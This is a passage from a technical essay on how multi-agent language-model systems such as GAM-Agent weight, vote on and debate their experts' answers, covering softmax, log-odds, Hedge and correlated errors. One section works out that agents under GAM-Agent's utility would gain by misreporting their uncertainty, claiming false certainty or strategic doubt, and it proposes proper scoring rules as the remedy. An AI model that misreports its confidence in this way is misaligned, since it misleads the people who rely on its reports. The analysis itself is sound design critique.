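| Uncertainty | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Simple rule, β = 1.5 | 0.489 | 0.312 | 0.199 |
| Full rule, η = 1.5 | 0.258 | 0.477 | 0.266 |

Agent 1 has the largest weight under the simple rule, but under the full rule agent 2 does, and even agent 3, which is very unsure, ranks slightly above agent 1. The agreement term acts as a soft majority vote, because every agent that resembles agent $k$ raises $k$'s score. In this example, agent 2 has the largest weight once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.49.

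The connection with voting is clearest if similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. Suppose two agents agree, a third disagrees, and all three are equally uncertain. Equal weights would give the pair 67% of the influence, and the full rule with the example's settings gives them 90%. Under the full rule, the third agent could not outweigh the pair even if it were completely sure and they were completely unsure. Under the simple rule it could, but only if each of the others were more uncertain than it by at least about 0.46. The uncertainty gaps in the worked example are too small on average for this. Agent 1 has the largest weight, 0.489, but agents 2 and 3 have 0.511 between them, so a weighted vote would choose their answer if they agreed.

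Dropping the agreement term was not obviously a mistake. In one of the published examples, the question is whether a cinema is crowded. The object expert finds two people among rows of empty seats. The text expert reports that there is no text and recommends skipping its analysis. Its confidence is justified, and its uncertainty of 0.083 is the lowest of the three, compared with 0.167 for the object expert and 0.213 for the scene expert. The simple rule therefore gives the text expert the largest weight, 37%, even though it has nothing to contribute.

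An agreement term would help here. If the object and scene responses had a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.1 to the text expert's, the full rule with the example's settings would cut the text expert's weight to 18%. But it would also penalise a text expert that had read the one sign that answered the question. The experts have different jobs, so their responses can differ without conflicting. Zhang and colleagues recognise the underlying problem in discussing two of their failed cases, where the program consulted the text expert about images that contained no text. They recommend choosing experts to suit the question.

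### Who chooses the weights?

In an ordinary game, each player chooses a strategy to raise its own payoff, but in GAM-Agent a formula sets all the agents' weights, as a central planner would. Conflict between the agents' utilities does not affect the procedure, which uses only the totals. The paper's equilibrium theorem concerns the agents' choice of responses and uncertainty, so it does not justify the weights.

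Zhang and colleagues argue that their derivation makes the weights a mathematical solution "rather than a simple heuristic rule". They are right that the rule now has a stated objective, which makes the design easier to criticise and improve, and the derivation did reveal the missing agreement term. But the objective is itself a design choice, and the entropy step turns any score into a softmax. If the designers had scored agents by response length, the same algebra would have made it optimal to give the most weight to the agent with the longest responses.

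Any set of positive weights is the softmax of its own logarithms, so every such set is optimal for some objective of this kind. The derivation therefore gives no evidence that the weights lead to better answers. That depends on whether an agent's score rises with its probability of being right.

### Softmax from noisy choices

Game theorists usually derive softmax differently, by assuming that players make mistakes. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (Gao and Pavel, 2017) describes a player who adds an independent random error to the payoff of each option and then picks the option with the highest result. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the player's probability of choosing each option is exactly the softmax of the payoffs. Economists call this a logit quantal response.

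*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) extended the idea from one player to several with the quantal response equilibrium, in which each player's expectations match the others' actual behaviour.

In the cube problem, an agent earned 2 points for reporting its own answer and 3 for matching the other agent. With a sharpness of 0.5, an agent that expects the other to keep its own answer half the time will keep its own 73% of the time. But if it expects the other to keep its answer 73% of the time too, keeping its own is less likely to produce a match, so it will do so only 58% of the time. Each agent's expectation matches the other's behaviour only when both keep their answers 64% of the time.

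GAM-Agent's derivation has no such mutual adjustment. *EvoQRE* (2026), which applies these ideas to traffic simulation, states that maximising a payoff plus entropy gives one agent's noisy best response, whereas a quantal response equilibrium requires every agent's response to be consistent with the others'. One could interpret GAM-Agent's weights as noisy choices by treating each weight as the probability that the integrator follows that expert. The integrator would then be the only one choosing, so this would be a single-agent decision, not a game.

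That interpretation would at least make predictions if it restricted the errors. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any game if the errors are flexible enough. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, reply that standard applications assume independent errors with the same distribution for every option. Under that assumption, a player must choose the better of two options at least half the time. For GAM-Agent, this implies that when two experts disagree, the integrator should follow the surer one more often, which anyone with the system's logs could check.

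### Softmax from a track record

The Hedge algorithm computes softmax weights from the agents' accumulated losses. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) credits it to Freund and Schapire, who published it in 1997. In the version given in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), every agent starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the algorithm picks an agent at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follows its advice. It then receives every agent's loss, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and multiplies each agent's weight by $e^{-\varepsilon \times \text{loss}}$.

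After many rounds, an agent's weight is proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon L}$, where $L$ is its total loss so far, so the normalised weights are a softmax of $-\varepsilon L$ across the agents. If three agents have made 4, 8 and 10 mistakes on 20 questions and $\varepsilon$ is 0.33, their shares of influence are 71%, 19% and 10%.

*Optimizing the Preconditioner* (2026) writes Hedge as an optimisation of nearly the same form as GAM-Agent's, with past losses in place of uncertainty. Hedge also comes with a guarantee. If each loss is between 0 and 1, its expected total loss over $T$ rounds with $K$ agents exceeds that of the best single agent by at most

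$$\sqrt{2T\ln K}.$$

With three agents and 1,000 questions, that is about 47 extra mistakes. The guarantee holds for any sequence of losses, so it doesn't require the agents to be honest or the questions to resemble each other.

GAM-Agent doesn't inherit this guarantee because it gets no feedback on whether an answer was right. It would need the correct answer after each question and a running record for each expert. Its weights depend instead on how uncertain the experts seem on the current question. If an expert always seemed certain but was always wrong, Hedge would soon reduce its weight to nearly zero, while GAM-Agent would keep giving it the largest weight. Both methods use the same exponential formula, so the guarantee comes from the observed losses and how Hedge uses them.

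### How the weights reach the answer

Hedge computes its outcome directly from the weights. It either picks an agent at random, using the weights as probabilities, or, in the version that *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) describes, takes the weighted average of the agents' forecasts. GAM-Agent does neither, and its weights can affect the wording of the answer only through the integrator, a language model that may not follow them.

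The paper's formulas include the weights among the integrator's inputs, but the sample prompt that Zhang and colleagues publish leaves them out. The prompt instructs the "Wise Integrator" to evaluate the experts' contributions, resolve contradictions and add its own insight if needed. Zhang and colleagues present it as a general description of the role that they would typically combine with more specific instructions, so those instructions may include the weights. Even so, a model given "weight: 0.489" has no defined way of giving an expert 48.9% of the influence over a written answer.

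The weights also help to decide whether the agents debate at all. Sharper weights make the group look more certain by giving less weight to its uncertain members. In the worked example, the plain average of the three uncertainties is 0.5, which would start a debate. At $\beta = 0.5$ the weighted average is 0.47, and the debate still goes ahead. At $\beta = 1.5$ it is 0.41, which is below the threshold of 0.45, so a debate would start only if the experts' claims clashed.

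This complicates the paper's test of different values of $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues ran GAM-Agent with the model InternVL3-14B on MMBench, a set of questions about images. As they raised $\beta$ from 0.5 to 3, the share of questions that led to a debate fell from 68% to 62%. Accuracy was 88.15% at 0.5, peaked at 88.80% at 1.5 and fell to 88.45% at 3. These small differences could come from the integrator's use of the weights, from the number of debates or from chance. A better test would keep the experts' responses and the debates fixed, give the integrator shuffled weights, and count how many of its answers changed.

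## Which weights would make the group right most often?

When agents choose between two answers and make mistakes independently, the most accurate weights come from statistics and don't require a game-theoretic model. Each agent gets a weight of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability of being right. GAM-Agent's softmax weights can differ from these by enough to change the group's answer. However, language models often make the same mistakes, and it is often hard to estimate each model's accuracy well enough to use the statistical rule. Methods that learn weights from data usually beat an equal vote over the same answers by only one or two percentage points.

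### Weighting votes by log-odds

Suppose the possible answers are A and B, and both are equally likely before anyone votes. Agent $i$ votes for the correct answer with probability $p_i$. Since the agents are independent, their probabilities multiply, and the odds of A after the vote are

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{votes})}{P(B \mid \text{votes})} = \prod_{i \text{ votes } A}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;\Big/ \prod_{j \text{ votes } B}\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}.$$

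Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. A is therefore the likelier answer exactly when its voters have the larger total weight, with

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

These weights are optimal because they choose the likelier answer for every possible pattern of votes, and no rule can do better than that. Nitzan and Paroush published the result in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman also derived it in 1984.

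The table shows how three rules divide influence among three agents with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. The softmax rule uses $U = 1-p$ as its uncertainty score.

| Rule | Agent 1 (90%) | Agent 2 (60%) | Agent 3 (60%) | Group is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal vote | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 79.2% |
| Softmax, β = 1.5 | 0.440 | 0.280 | 0.280 | 79.2% |
| Log-odds | 0.730 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 90.0% |

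When agents 2 and 3 both disagree with agent 1, the odds are still 9 to 2.25 in agent 1's favour, so agent 1 is right four times out of five. Under the log-odds rule, the group always chooses agent 1's answer. At least six agents with 60% accuracy would have to agree on the other answer to outweigh agent 1.

Under softmax, the two weaker agents together have 56% of the influence, so they win whenever they agree. To outweigh them, agent 1 needs $e^{-\beta U_1}$ to be more than twice $e^{-\beta U_2}$, which means its uncertainty must be lower than theirs by more than $\ln 2/\beta$, or about 0.46 here. The actual gap is 0.3, so $\beta$ would have to exceed 2.31 for agent 1 to outweigh them.

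Choosing a larger $\beta$ isn't a general solution, because no single value reproduces the log-odds rule. If agents 2 and 3 are each right 60% of the time, agent 1 should overrule them when its accuracy exceeds 69%, and softmax sets that threshold only if $\beta$ is 7.5. If they are each right 75% of the time, the threshold should be 90%, which requires a $\beta$ of 4.6. Softmax also gives every agent a positive weight. Under the log-odds rule, an agent that is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong has a negative weight because its vote is evidence for the other answer.

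Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the rule to questions with $K$ options. If an agent's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, its best weight is

$$w_i = \log\frac{(K-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

With four options, agent 1 still outweighs the other two combined, by 3.30 to 3.01. With ten options, the other two outweigh agent 1, by 5.21 to 4.39. Two independent agents would rarely pick the same one of nine wrong answers, so their agreement is strong evidence that they are right. The assumption of independence also matters most in this case.

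### Estimating each agent's accuracy

The simplest way to estimate $p$ is to test each agent on questions with known answers. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, point out that when $p$ is estimated, no rule is best for all possible accuracies. Small tests are a particular problem because an agent with a true accuracy of 90% gets ten questions out of ten right about 35% of the time, and its estimated log-odds are then infinite. For small tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a safer weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight can't exceed 0.5, so it makes less use of a very accurate agent.

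Ai and colleagues estimate each agent's accuracy from how often the agents agree, without using any known answers. In the example above, agent 1 would agree with each of the others 58% of the time, and they would agree with each other 52% of the time. If every agent does better than chance, these three rates are enough to work out all three accuracies. But the method assumes that the agents make mistakes independently. If two agents were copies of one model and always made the same mistakes, they would both appear to be right every time.

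They tried the estimated weights on a group made up of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. The tasks were choosing the better of two replies, answering exam questions, and predicting which women would drop out of a telephone programme on maternal health.

| Task | Equal vote | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reply (UltraFeedback) | 72.21% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
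| Exam questions (MMLU) | 89.32% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| Dropout (ARMMAN) | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

The weights beat an equal vote on all three tasks, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. On MMLU, the group did worse than its best member. This could not happen if the weights were correct and the members made mistakes independently, so at least one of those conditions did not hold. Ai and colleagues reply that nobody can identify the best member without known answers. That is fair for unlabelled data, but a small labelled test would often be enough to identify a member that is clearly better than the rest.

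They also prove that an equal vote is optimal when the agents are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent. GAM-Agent's experts are copies of one model, so unless their prompts make some more accurate than others, weights can only help by using information about the particular question, such as how sure each expert is of its answer.

### When confidence doesn't match accuracy

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Log-odds weights are very sensitive to overconfidence. An agent that reports 99% confidence gets a weight of 4.6, while one that reports 80% gets 1.4.

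Suppose three agents are each right 60% of the time, but agent 1 reports 99% confidence and the others report 60%. The log-odds rule would always follow agent 1, so the group would be right 60% of the time. With softmax weights and $\beta = 1.5$, the majority would decide, and the group would be right 64.8% of the time. Softmax makes it harder for one agent to overrule two, which makes the group right less often when reported confidence is accurate but limits the damage when it is not. This is a better argument for GAM-Agent's weights than the derivation from utilities.

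Some confidence measures are much better than others. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) sampled 128 solutions from the small model Qwen3-1.7B for each of 12,032 exam questions. When the model estimated the probability that its own answer was right, a correct answer got a higher estimate than an incorrect one only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The quarter of answers with the highest estimates were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all answers. Averaging the estimates over eight samples raised the 47% to 61%.

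Checking how much the eight samples agreed worked even better, at 70%. The most consistent quarter were right 59% of the time. These results come from one small model with very random sampling, so larger models may well judge their own answers better. GAM-Agent uses a third kind of measure, the spread of token probabilities, which could do better or worse than the other two.

Consistency can also mislead. In an exploratory test on 46 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude models chose the same wrong answer, their average confidence was still about 0.85 and 0.78. A rule that favours confident agents would give these mistakes extra weight.

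### When agents share their mistakes

Shared mistakes can make a weighted vote worse than a single agent. Suppose agent 1 is right 70% of the time, and agents 2 and 3 are each right 65% of the time. Under the log-odds rule, the pair outweighs agent 1 by 1.24 to 0.85. If all three are independent, the group is right 74.1% of the time. But if agents 2 and 3 always give the same answer, the rule counts one opinion twice, so the pair decides every question and the group is right only 65% of the time.

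Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake, using more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. The difference is partly because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but shared errors make a vote less accurate whatever their cause.

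Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. Two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so choosing better models for a group may make their votes less independent.

When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

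Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If $k$ models' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\varphi$, their votes are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

independent ones. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine votes worth 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.6.

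The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, whereas a simulation of independent voters reached about 94%. Across four datasets, established weighting methods closed at most 11% of this kind of gap, even when Kohli used the correct answers to calculate the weights. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. This doesn't change the main point, because weighting only changes how much each vote counts and can't add information that the votes lack.

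A rule that selects one of the agents' answers also can't be right when all of them are wrong. If that happens on 5% of questions, the rule can't score above 95%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and found that, on open-ended mathematics, programming and science questions, all of them failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. When the science questions were multiple-choice, at least one model chose correctly on almost every question, though some of those choices may have been lucky guesses. An integrator like GAM-Agent's could in principle exceed the limit by writing an answer that no agent proposed.

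### Learning who should talk and who should try again

Weights can apply to the connections between agents instead of their votes. *OPTAGENT* (Bi, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses them to decide which agents should talk to each other. It gives copies of a model different profiles, such as "explainer" or "deductive reasoner". Each pair starts with a connection score, the product of the two agents' average self-rated confidence scores on ten problems.

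During training, two agents discuss a question, and a separate model that has the correct answer comments on whether they solved it and reasoned well. Another model then keeps or deletes the connection between the two agents, and the program raises or lowers that connection's score by a fixed percentage. Training uses only three questions per dataset. On new questions, pairs talk in order of score, highest first, until every agent has taken part. The agents then vote, and each vote counts equally.

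With five copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, OPTAGENT scored 87.3% on GSM8K, compared with 78% for ordinary debate, and 34.6% on the harder MATH problems, compared with 30%. It cost about as much to run as debate. However, adding profiles alone raised debate's GSM8K score to 83%, so profiles account for about half of that gain. With three agents, they account for all of it. Giving every connection the same starting score worked about as well as basing the scores on confidence, probably because the agents reported similar confidence. Each test used only 100 questions, and Bi and colleagues didn't compare OPTAGENT with a vote over independent answers, which often beats debate.

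*Weak-Link Optimization for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Collaboration* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses weights to decide which agents get more attempts. Its system, WORC, has four agents that work in sequence. The first collects information, the second interprets the problem, the third plans the reasoning and the fourth solves the problem. A mistake at any stage can spoil everything after it, so it makes more sense to give the weakest agent extra attempts than to reduce its influence.

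To find good weights, WORC runs a swarm search, which keeps several candidate sets of weights and repeatedly moves them towards the best ones found so far. A model grades the agents' outputs to guide the search. A small neural network then learns to predict weights for new kinds of tasks. If the program has $B$ extra attempts to distribute, agent $i$ gets approximately

$$B\,\frac{e^{\tau(1-w_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\tau(1-w_j)}},$$

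where $\tau$ controls how strongly the formula favours weak agents. This is a softmax again, but here a low weight earns an agent more computation. Another model picks the best attempt at each stage.

Over six benchmarks, WORC with GPT-4o averaged 82.2% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the same four agents without extra attempts. Giving every agent one extra attempt raised the average to 80.0%, so more than half of WORC's gain came from trying again and the remaining 2.2 points came from directing the extra attempts. WORC cost 81% more to run than the original system. Bian and colleagues' cost analysis gives different accuracies, 79.7% without WORC and 81.7% with it, which would make the total gain two points.

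### Learning when to overturn a majority

He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied how often one agent should overrule two in *Minority Sentinel*. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions for two rounds and ended split two to one on 686 of them. The lone agent was right in 175 of these splits (25.5%). Always following it would have lowered accuracy by 19 points, but following it only when it was right would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

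Sakai and colleagues try to do this without known answers, by letting uncertain voters delegate. They divide their 128 samples into 16 groups of eight, and each group votes for its most common answer. A group whose samples mostly agree keeps most of its vote and passes the rest to groups with similar reasoning. Those groups keep some of what they receive and pass on the remainder, until all the weight is assigned to answers.

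They also derive when a minority wins. Suppose $k$ of $n$ groups vote for answer A and the other $m$ for answer B, and that the groups on each side behave alike. If a group on side $X$ keeps a share $\alpha_X$ of its vote and sends a fraction $\lambda_X$ of the rest to the other side, B wins when

$$n\left(\frac{1-\alpha_A}{\alpha_A}\lambda_A - \frac{1-\alpha_B}{\alpha_B}\lambda_B\right) > k-m.$$

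On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten reasoned in unrelated ways and sent 53% of their delegated weight to the six, whose reasoning was very similar. The left side of the inequality came to 5.4, above the margin of 4, so the minority won. However, the inequality does not depend on which answer is correct. On an engineering question with equal support for two answers, the groups with the wrong answer were more consistent, and they won.

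Overall, delegation scored 42.2% and the majority vote 40.7%. Part of this difference may come from ties, which Sakai and colleagues counted as wrong for the majority vote, although even a random choice would get some of them right. Their main comparison also lacks a vote over all 128 individual samples, which would use more information than a vote over 16 groups. The room for improvement was small, because at least one group had the right answer on only 44.7% of questions.

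He and colleagues use known answers instead. Their program, Minority Sentinel, describes each debate with 22 features, including how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the lone agent kept its position and how GPT-4o scored the arguments. It trains a set of decision trees on these features to predict when the lone agent is right. On debates not used in training, it overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, for a net gain of 1.71 points.

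When GPT-4o read the full debates and chose the winner, it corrected 70 wrong answers but replaced 94 correct ones with wrong ones, lowering accuracy by 1.37 points. This is discouraging for systems such as GAM-Agent that rely on a model to read the agents' responses and settle disagreements, although a stronger model might do better.

Minority Sentinel's gain is probably somewhat inflated. The program overturns a majority only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each of six datasets using the same predictions on which they measured the gain. One of the datasets had only 33 splits. With a single threshold for all six, also chosen with hindsight, the gain falls to 1.08 points.

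## Is there an equilibrium, and do the models play it?

GAM-Agent's game has an equilibrium if agents can choose only how much uncertainty to report. In the simplest version, every agent then reports no uncertainty, so all the weights are equal and the uncertainty scores have no effect. But GAM-Agent's program measures the uncertainty, so the agents have nothing to choose. No part of their utility depends on whether the answer is right. In other experiments, researchers did tell language models their payoffs. The models sometimes acted on them, but the rest of the prompt often had more influence.

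### Four separate claims

A proof that an equilibrium exists does not by itself show that the agents' discussion will lead to it, that the discussion will end, or that the final answer will be right.

In the cube game, agent 1 starts with 18 and agent 2 with 31. Each gets more utility from matching the other than from keeping its own answer, so both reporting 18 and both reporting 31 are equilibria. If both agents make their best response to the other's last answer in every round, they keep swapping answers and never reach an equilibrium. They would still disagree when a three-round limit ended the debate. If they took turns, they would agree after one move, on 31 (the right answer) if agent 1 moved first and on 18 (the wrong one) if agent 2 did.

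ECON, which trains its agents, has both an equilibrium theorem and a regret bound, so its theory also covers how the agents reach equilibrium. Convergence does not guarantee accuracy, however. In Choi and colleagues' counting model, beliefs change less and less as the tallies grow, but the average agent is no more likely to be right than at the start.

### GAM-Agent's existence theorem

Zhang and colleagues base their existence theorem on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. A set of choices, one for each agent, is an equilibrium if every choice is a best response to the others, so that no agent gains by changing alone. Such a set is a fixed point because the agents' best responses to it include the set itself. When the choice is a single number between 0 and 1, a fixed point must exist because a continuous curve that crosses a square from its left edge to its right edge has to meet the diagonal,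 where the response equals the choice. Kakutani's theorem extends this to many agents at once and allows several best responses to tie.

The theorem requires each agent's set of choices to be closed, bounded and convex, meaning that any blend of two choices is also a choice. The agent's utility must also be continuous and quasi-concave, meaning that it has no dip between two high points as the agent varies its own choice. Written answers don't meet the first requirement, because no text lies 30% of the way from one description of a picture to another.

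Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and deal with it by assuming that an agent chooses only the uncertainty $U_i$ it reports, any number from 0 to 1. They also suggest that a few continuous internal parameters might determine both the response and its uncertainty, but don't say what these parameters would be.

As a fallback, GAM-Agent mentions equilibria in which agents choose at random. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if players may choose among their options at random. A model that writes at most 1,000 tokens from a fixed vocabulary has finitely many possible responses, so almost any debate has such an equilibrium whatever its utilities, even if they reward agents for the number of commas in their answers. GAM-Agent's experts couldn't have played an equilibrium that requires random choices in the main experiments, because they used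 greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

### What the agents would report

Zhang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists without working out what it is. Under the reporting assumption, this takes only a few lines. Suppose first that the weights stay fixed while an agent chooses its report. Raising $U_i$ affects only two parts of its utility, the confidence part $w_i(1-U_i)$ and its share of the penalty, $-\gamma w_iU_i$. Therefore

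$$\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial U_i} = -(1+\gamma)\,w_i.$$

This is negative whatever the other agents do, since softmax weights are always positive. Utility is also linear in $U_i$, so the theorem's requirements hold. Every agent reports 0, and if there are three, the program updates their weights to a third each. The group's average uncertainty is then 0, so a debate starts only if the experts' claims conflict, and it ends after one round.

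In this equilibrium, the text expert in the cinema example would lose its undeserved advantage, but the scores would also lose any useful information they contained. The group would return to equal weights, which the utilities were supposed to improve on.

An agent that understood the weight formula would also consider how its report changes the weights. Take three agents that fully agree, so that every similarity is 1, with $\beta = 1.5$, and let agents 2 and 3 report 0. Agent 1's utility is

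$$u_1 = w_1(1-U_1) + \lambda(1-w_1) - \gamma w_1U_1, \qquad w_1 = \frac{e^{-1.5U_1}}{e^{-1.5U_1}+2}.$$

At $U_1 = 0$, its weight is 1/3, and the weight falls at a rate of $\beta w_1(1-w_1) = 1/3$ as it raises its report. Each unit of weight that it gives up costs it 1 through the confidence part but earns it $\lambda$ through the agreement term, because the weight goes to agents that agree with it. Altogether,

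$$\left.\frac{du_1}{dU_1}\right|_{U_1=0} = -\frac{1-\lambda}{3} - \frac{1+\gamma}{3} = -\frac{2+\gamma-\lambda}{3}.$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $2+\gamma$, an agent can raise its utility by claiming even slight doubt. Below that value, claiming slight doubt doesn't raise its utility, but claiming a lot of doubt might. The table gives agent 1's utility when $\lambda = 1.7$ and $\gamma = 0.1$.

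| Uncertainty that agent 1 reports | Its weight | Its utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 1.467 |
| 0.3 | 0.242 | 1.451 |
| 0.5 | 0.191 | 1.461 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.519 |

Agent 1 does best by claiming complete doubt, and this holds whenever $\lambda$ exceeds about $1.43 + 0.43\gamma$. Its utility also dips between two high points, so the theorem's quasi-concavity requirement fails. Equilibria still exist in this example, but they are odd. In one, two agents claim complete doubt and the third claims complete certainty, although all three gave the same answer.

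Without a published value for $\lambda$, it is impossible to say which case applies to GAM-Agent. No term in the formula refers to the correct answer, so three agents that agree on a wrong answer and report no uncertainty still reach the maximum total utility, $1+2\lambda$.

### Agents without a choice

GAM-Agent's agents probably can't bluff, because the program computes $U_i$ from token probabilities or hedging words. But this also removes the only choice the agents had under the reporting assumption. If each player has just one option, every outcome is an equilibrium, because no player has anything to switch to.

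The experts' wording affects their scores. With GPT-4o, an expert could lower its uncertainty by leaving out "possibly", without changing its answer. However, the published expert prompts ask for things like a list of visible objects and don't mention utilities or weights, so an expert has no reason to do this. Zhang and colleagues also allow a variant closer to the theorem, in which a confidence value for each expert sets its weight during the debate. If the expert states this value itself, it can choose what to report and has a reason to claim certainty.

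Another option is to treat the prompts as the moves. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) defines a game in which each of two players picks a prompt, a fixed language model turns each prompt into probabilities for the possible actions, and the actions determine the payoffs. An equilibrium is a pair of prompts where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Zhu proves that one exists if each player has a finite list of prompts and may choose among them at random.

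Prompts limit what a player can do, because there may be no prompt on the list that leads the model to produce the best action. Zhu points out that a player who chooses prompts can therefore never do better against a fixed opponent than one who chooses actions directly. The framework would suit two companies whose models negotiate with each other. In GAM-Agent, though, one designer writes all the prompts, so the game would have only one player.

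### Rewarding honest reports

Designers can write a utility that makes honesty the best policy, but it has to refer to the truth. The Brier score does this. Let $y$ be 0 if the agent's answer turns out to be right and 1 if it turns out to be wrong, and pay the agent

$$1-(U-y)^2.$$

If the agent thinks its probability of being wrong is $q$, it expects to receive

$$1 - q(1-U)^2 - (1-q)U^2 = 1 - q(1-q) - (U-q)^2.$$

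The agent's report affects only the last term, so the agent does best by reporting $U = q$. A payment that makes honest reporting the best choice is called a proper scoring rule. The table compares three payments for an agent with a 30% chance of being wrong.

| Reported uncertainty | Confidence only: $1-U$ | Distance from outcome: $1-\lvert U-y\rvert$ | Brier: $1-(U-y)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
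| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

GAM-Agent's utility rewards confidence alone, so an agent does best by reporting 0. Reporting 0 is also best if the penalty is the distance between the report and the outcome, even though that penalty depends on the truth. Squaring the distance penalises large errors heavily enough to discourage exaggeration.

Adding the Brier score to GAM-Agent's utility wouldn't be enough to make agents report their uncertainty accurately. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a fixed weight of one third, an agent with a 30% chance of being wrong would report about 12%, because it would still gain from looking more certain than it is.

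Honest reports also don't guarantee good answers. An agent could earn the full Brier payment by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting complete uncertainty. If the agent chooses both its answer and its report, the designer can add one point for a right answer. An honest agent's expected payment is then $1+(1-q)^2$, where $q$ is its chance of being wrong. This payment increases as $q$ falls, so it rewards the agent for finding the right answer as well as for reporting its doubts honestly.

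The program can't compute a Brier-score reward during a debate on a new question, because it would need to know the right answer. It can always compute GAM-Agent's utility, which doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. A designer can still use the Brier score on questions with known answers, either to train the agents or to adjust their uncertainty scores. If the adjusted scores were accurate, the program could turn them into log-odds weights for new questions.

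### When GAM-Agent stops debating

GAM-Agent limits the number of rounds, so every debate ends. Zhang and colleagues report that with a limit of ten rounds, 88% to 94% of cases stopped before reaching it, which they call natural convergence. Depending on the model, 63% to 72% of cases ended because the average uncertainty fell below 0.15, and about 22% to 25% because it changed by less than 0.01 in a round.

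Neither condition requires the experts to agree. Suppose three experts give different answers, each with an uncertainty of 0.1. Their conflict can start a debate, but if their scores stay the same, the debate ends after one round even though no expert has changed its answer. A debate can also end because uncertainty has barely changed, so a group that moves from 0.600 to 0.595 stops while it is still very unsure. The program never checks whether an agent could raise its utility by doing something else, so the end of a debate is not evidence that the agents have reached an equilibrium.

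Zhang and colleagues also describe uncertainty as falling exponentially, by 39.9% per round for InternVL3-78B. They fitted this curve to measurements, and it doesn't hold for every kind of question. On logic questions, the same model's uncertainty fell only from 0.66 to 0.55 over three rounds.

Uncertainty can fall without the answer improving. Agents that read the same provisional answer may repeat it with more certainty whether or not it is right. The weighted average uncertainty can also fall because weight moves to the experts that seem most certain. On the logic questions, the weight of Qwen2.5VL-72B's text-reading expert rose from 0.35 to 0.46 over three rounds.

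Some evidence supports the scores. On MMBench, Zhang and colleagues measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of only 0.04 for GAM-Agent with Qwen2.5VL-72B and 0.03 with InternVL3-78B, which suggests that the surer answers were right more often. However, this compares different questions, so it doesn't establish that lowering the uncertainty on one question makes its answer more likely to be right.

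The small gap is also hard to reconcile with the logic questions, which came from MMBench too. Qwen's uncertainty on them was still 0.54 at the end, a confidence of 0.46. That would be well calibrated only if about 46% of the answers were right, but GAM-Agent with Qwen scored above 90% on MMBench as a whole.

A more direct test is whether accuracy rises when more rounds are allowed. With Qwen2.5VL-7B on MMBench, GAM-Agent scored 82.97% without debate, 86.21% with at most one round and 86.53% with at most three. Raising the limit from three rounds to nine added less than 0.1 points. Whatever the later rounds did to uncertainty, nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from the first. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues tightened the stopping threshold from 0.15 to 0.10. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, and the debates took 25% to 31% more rounds.

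### Two agents that provably settle

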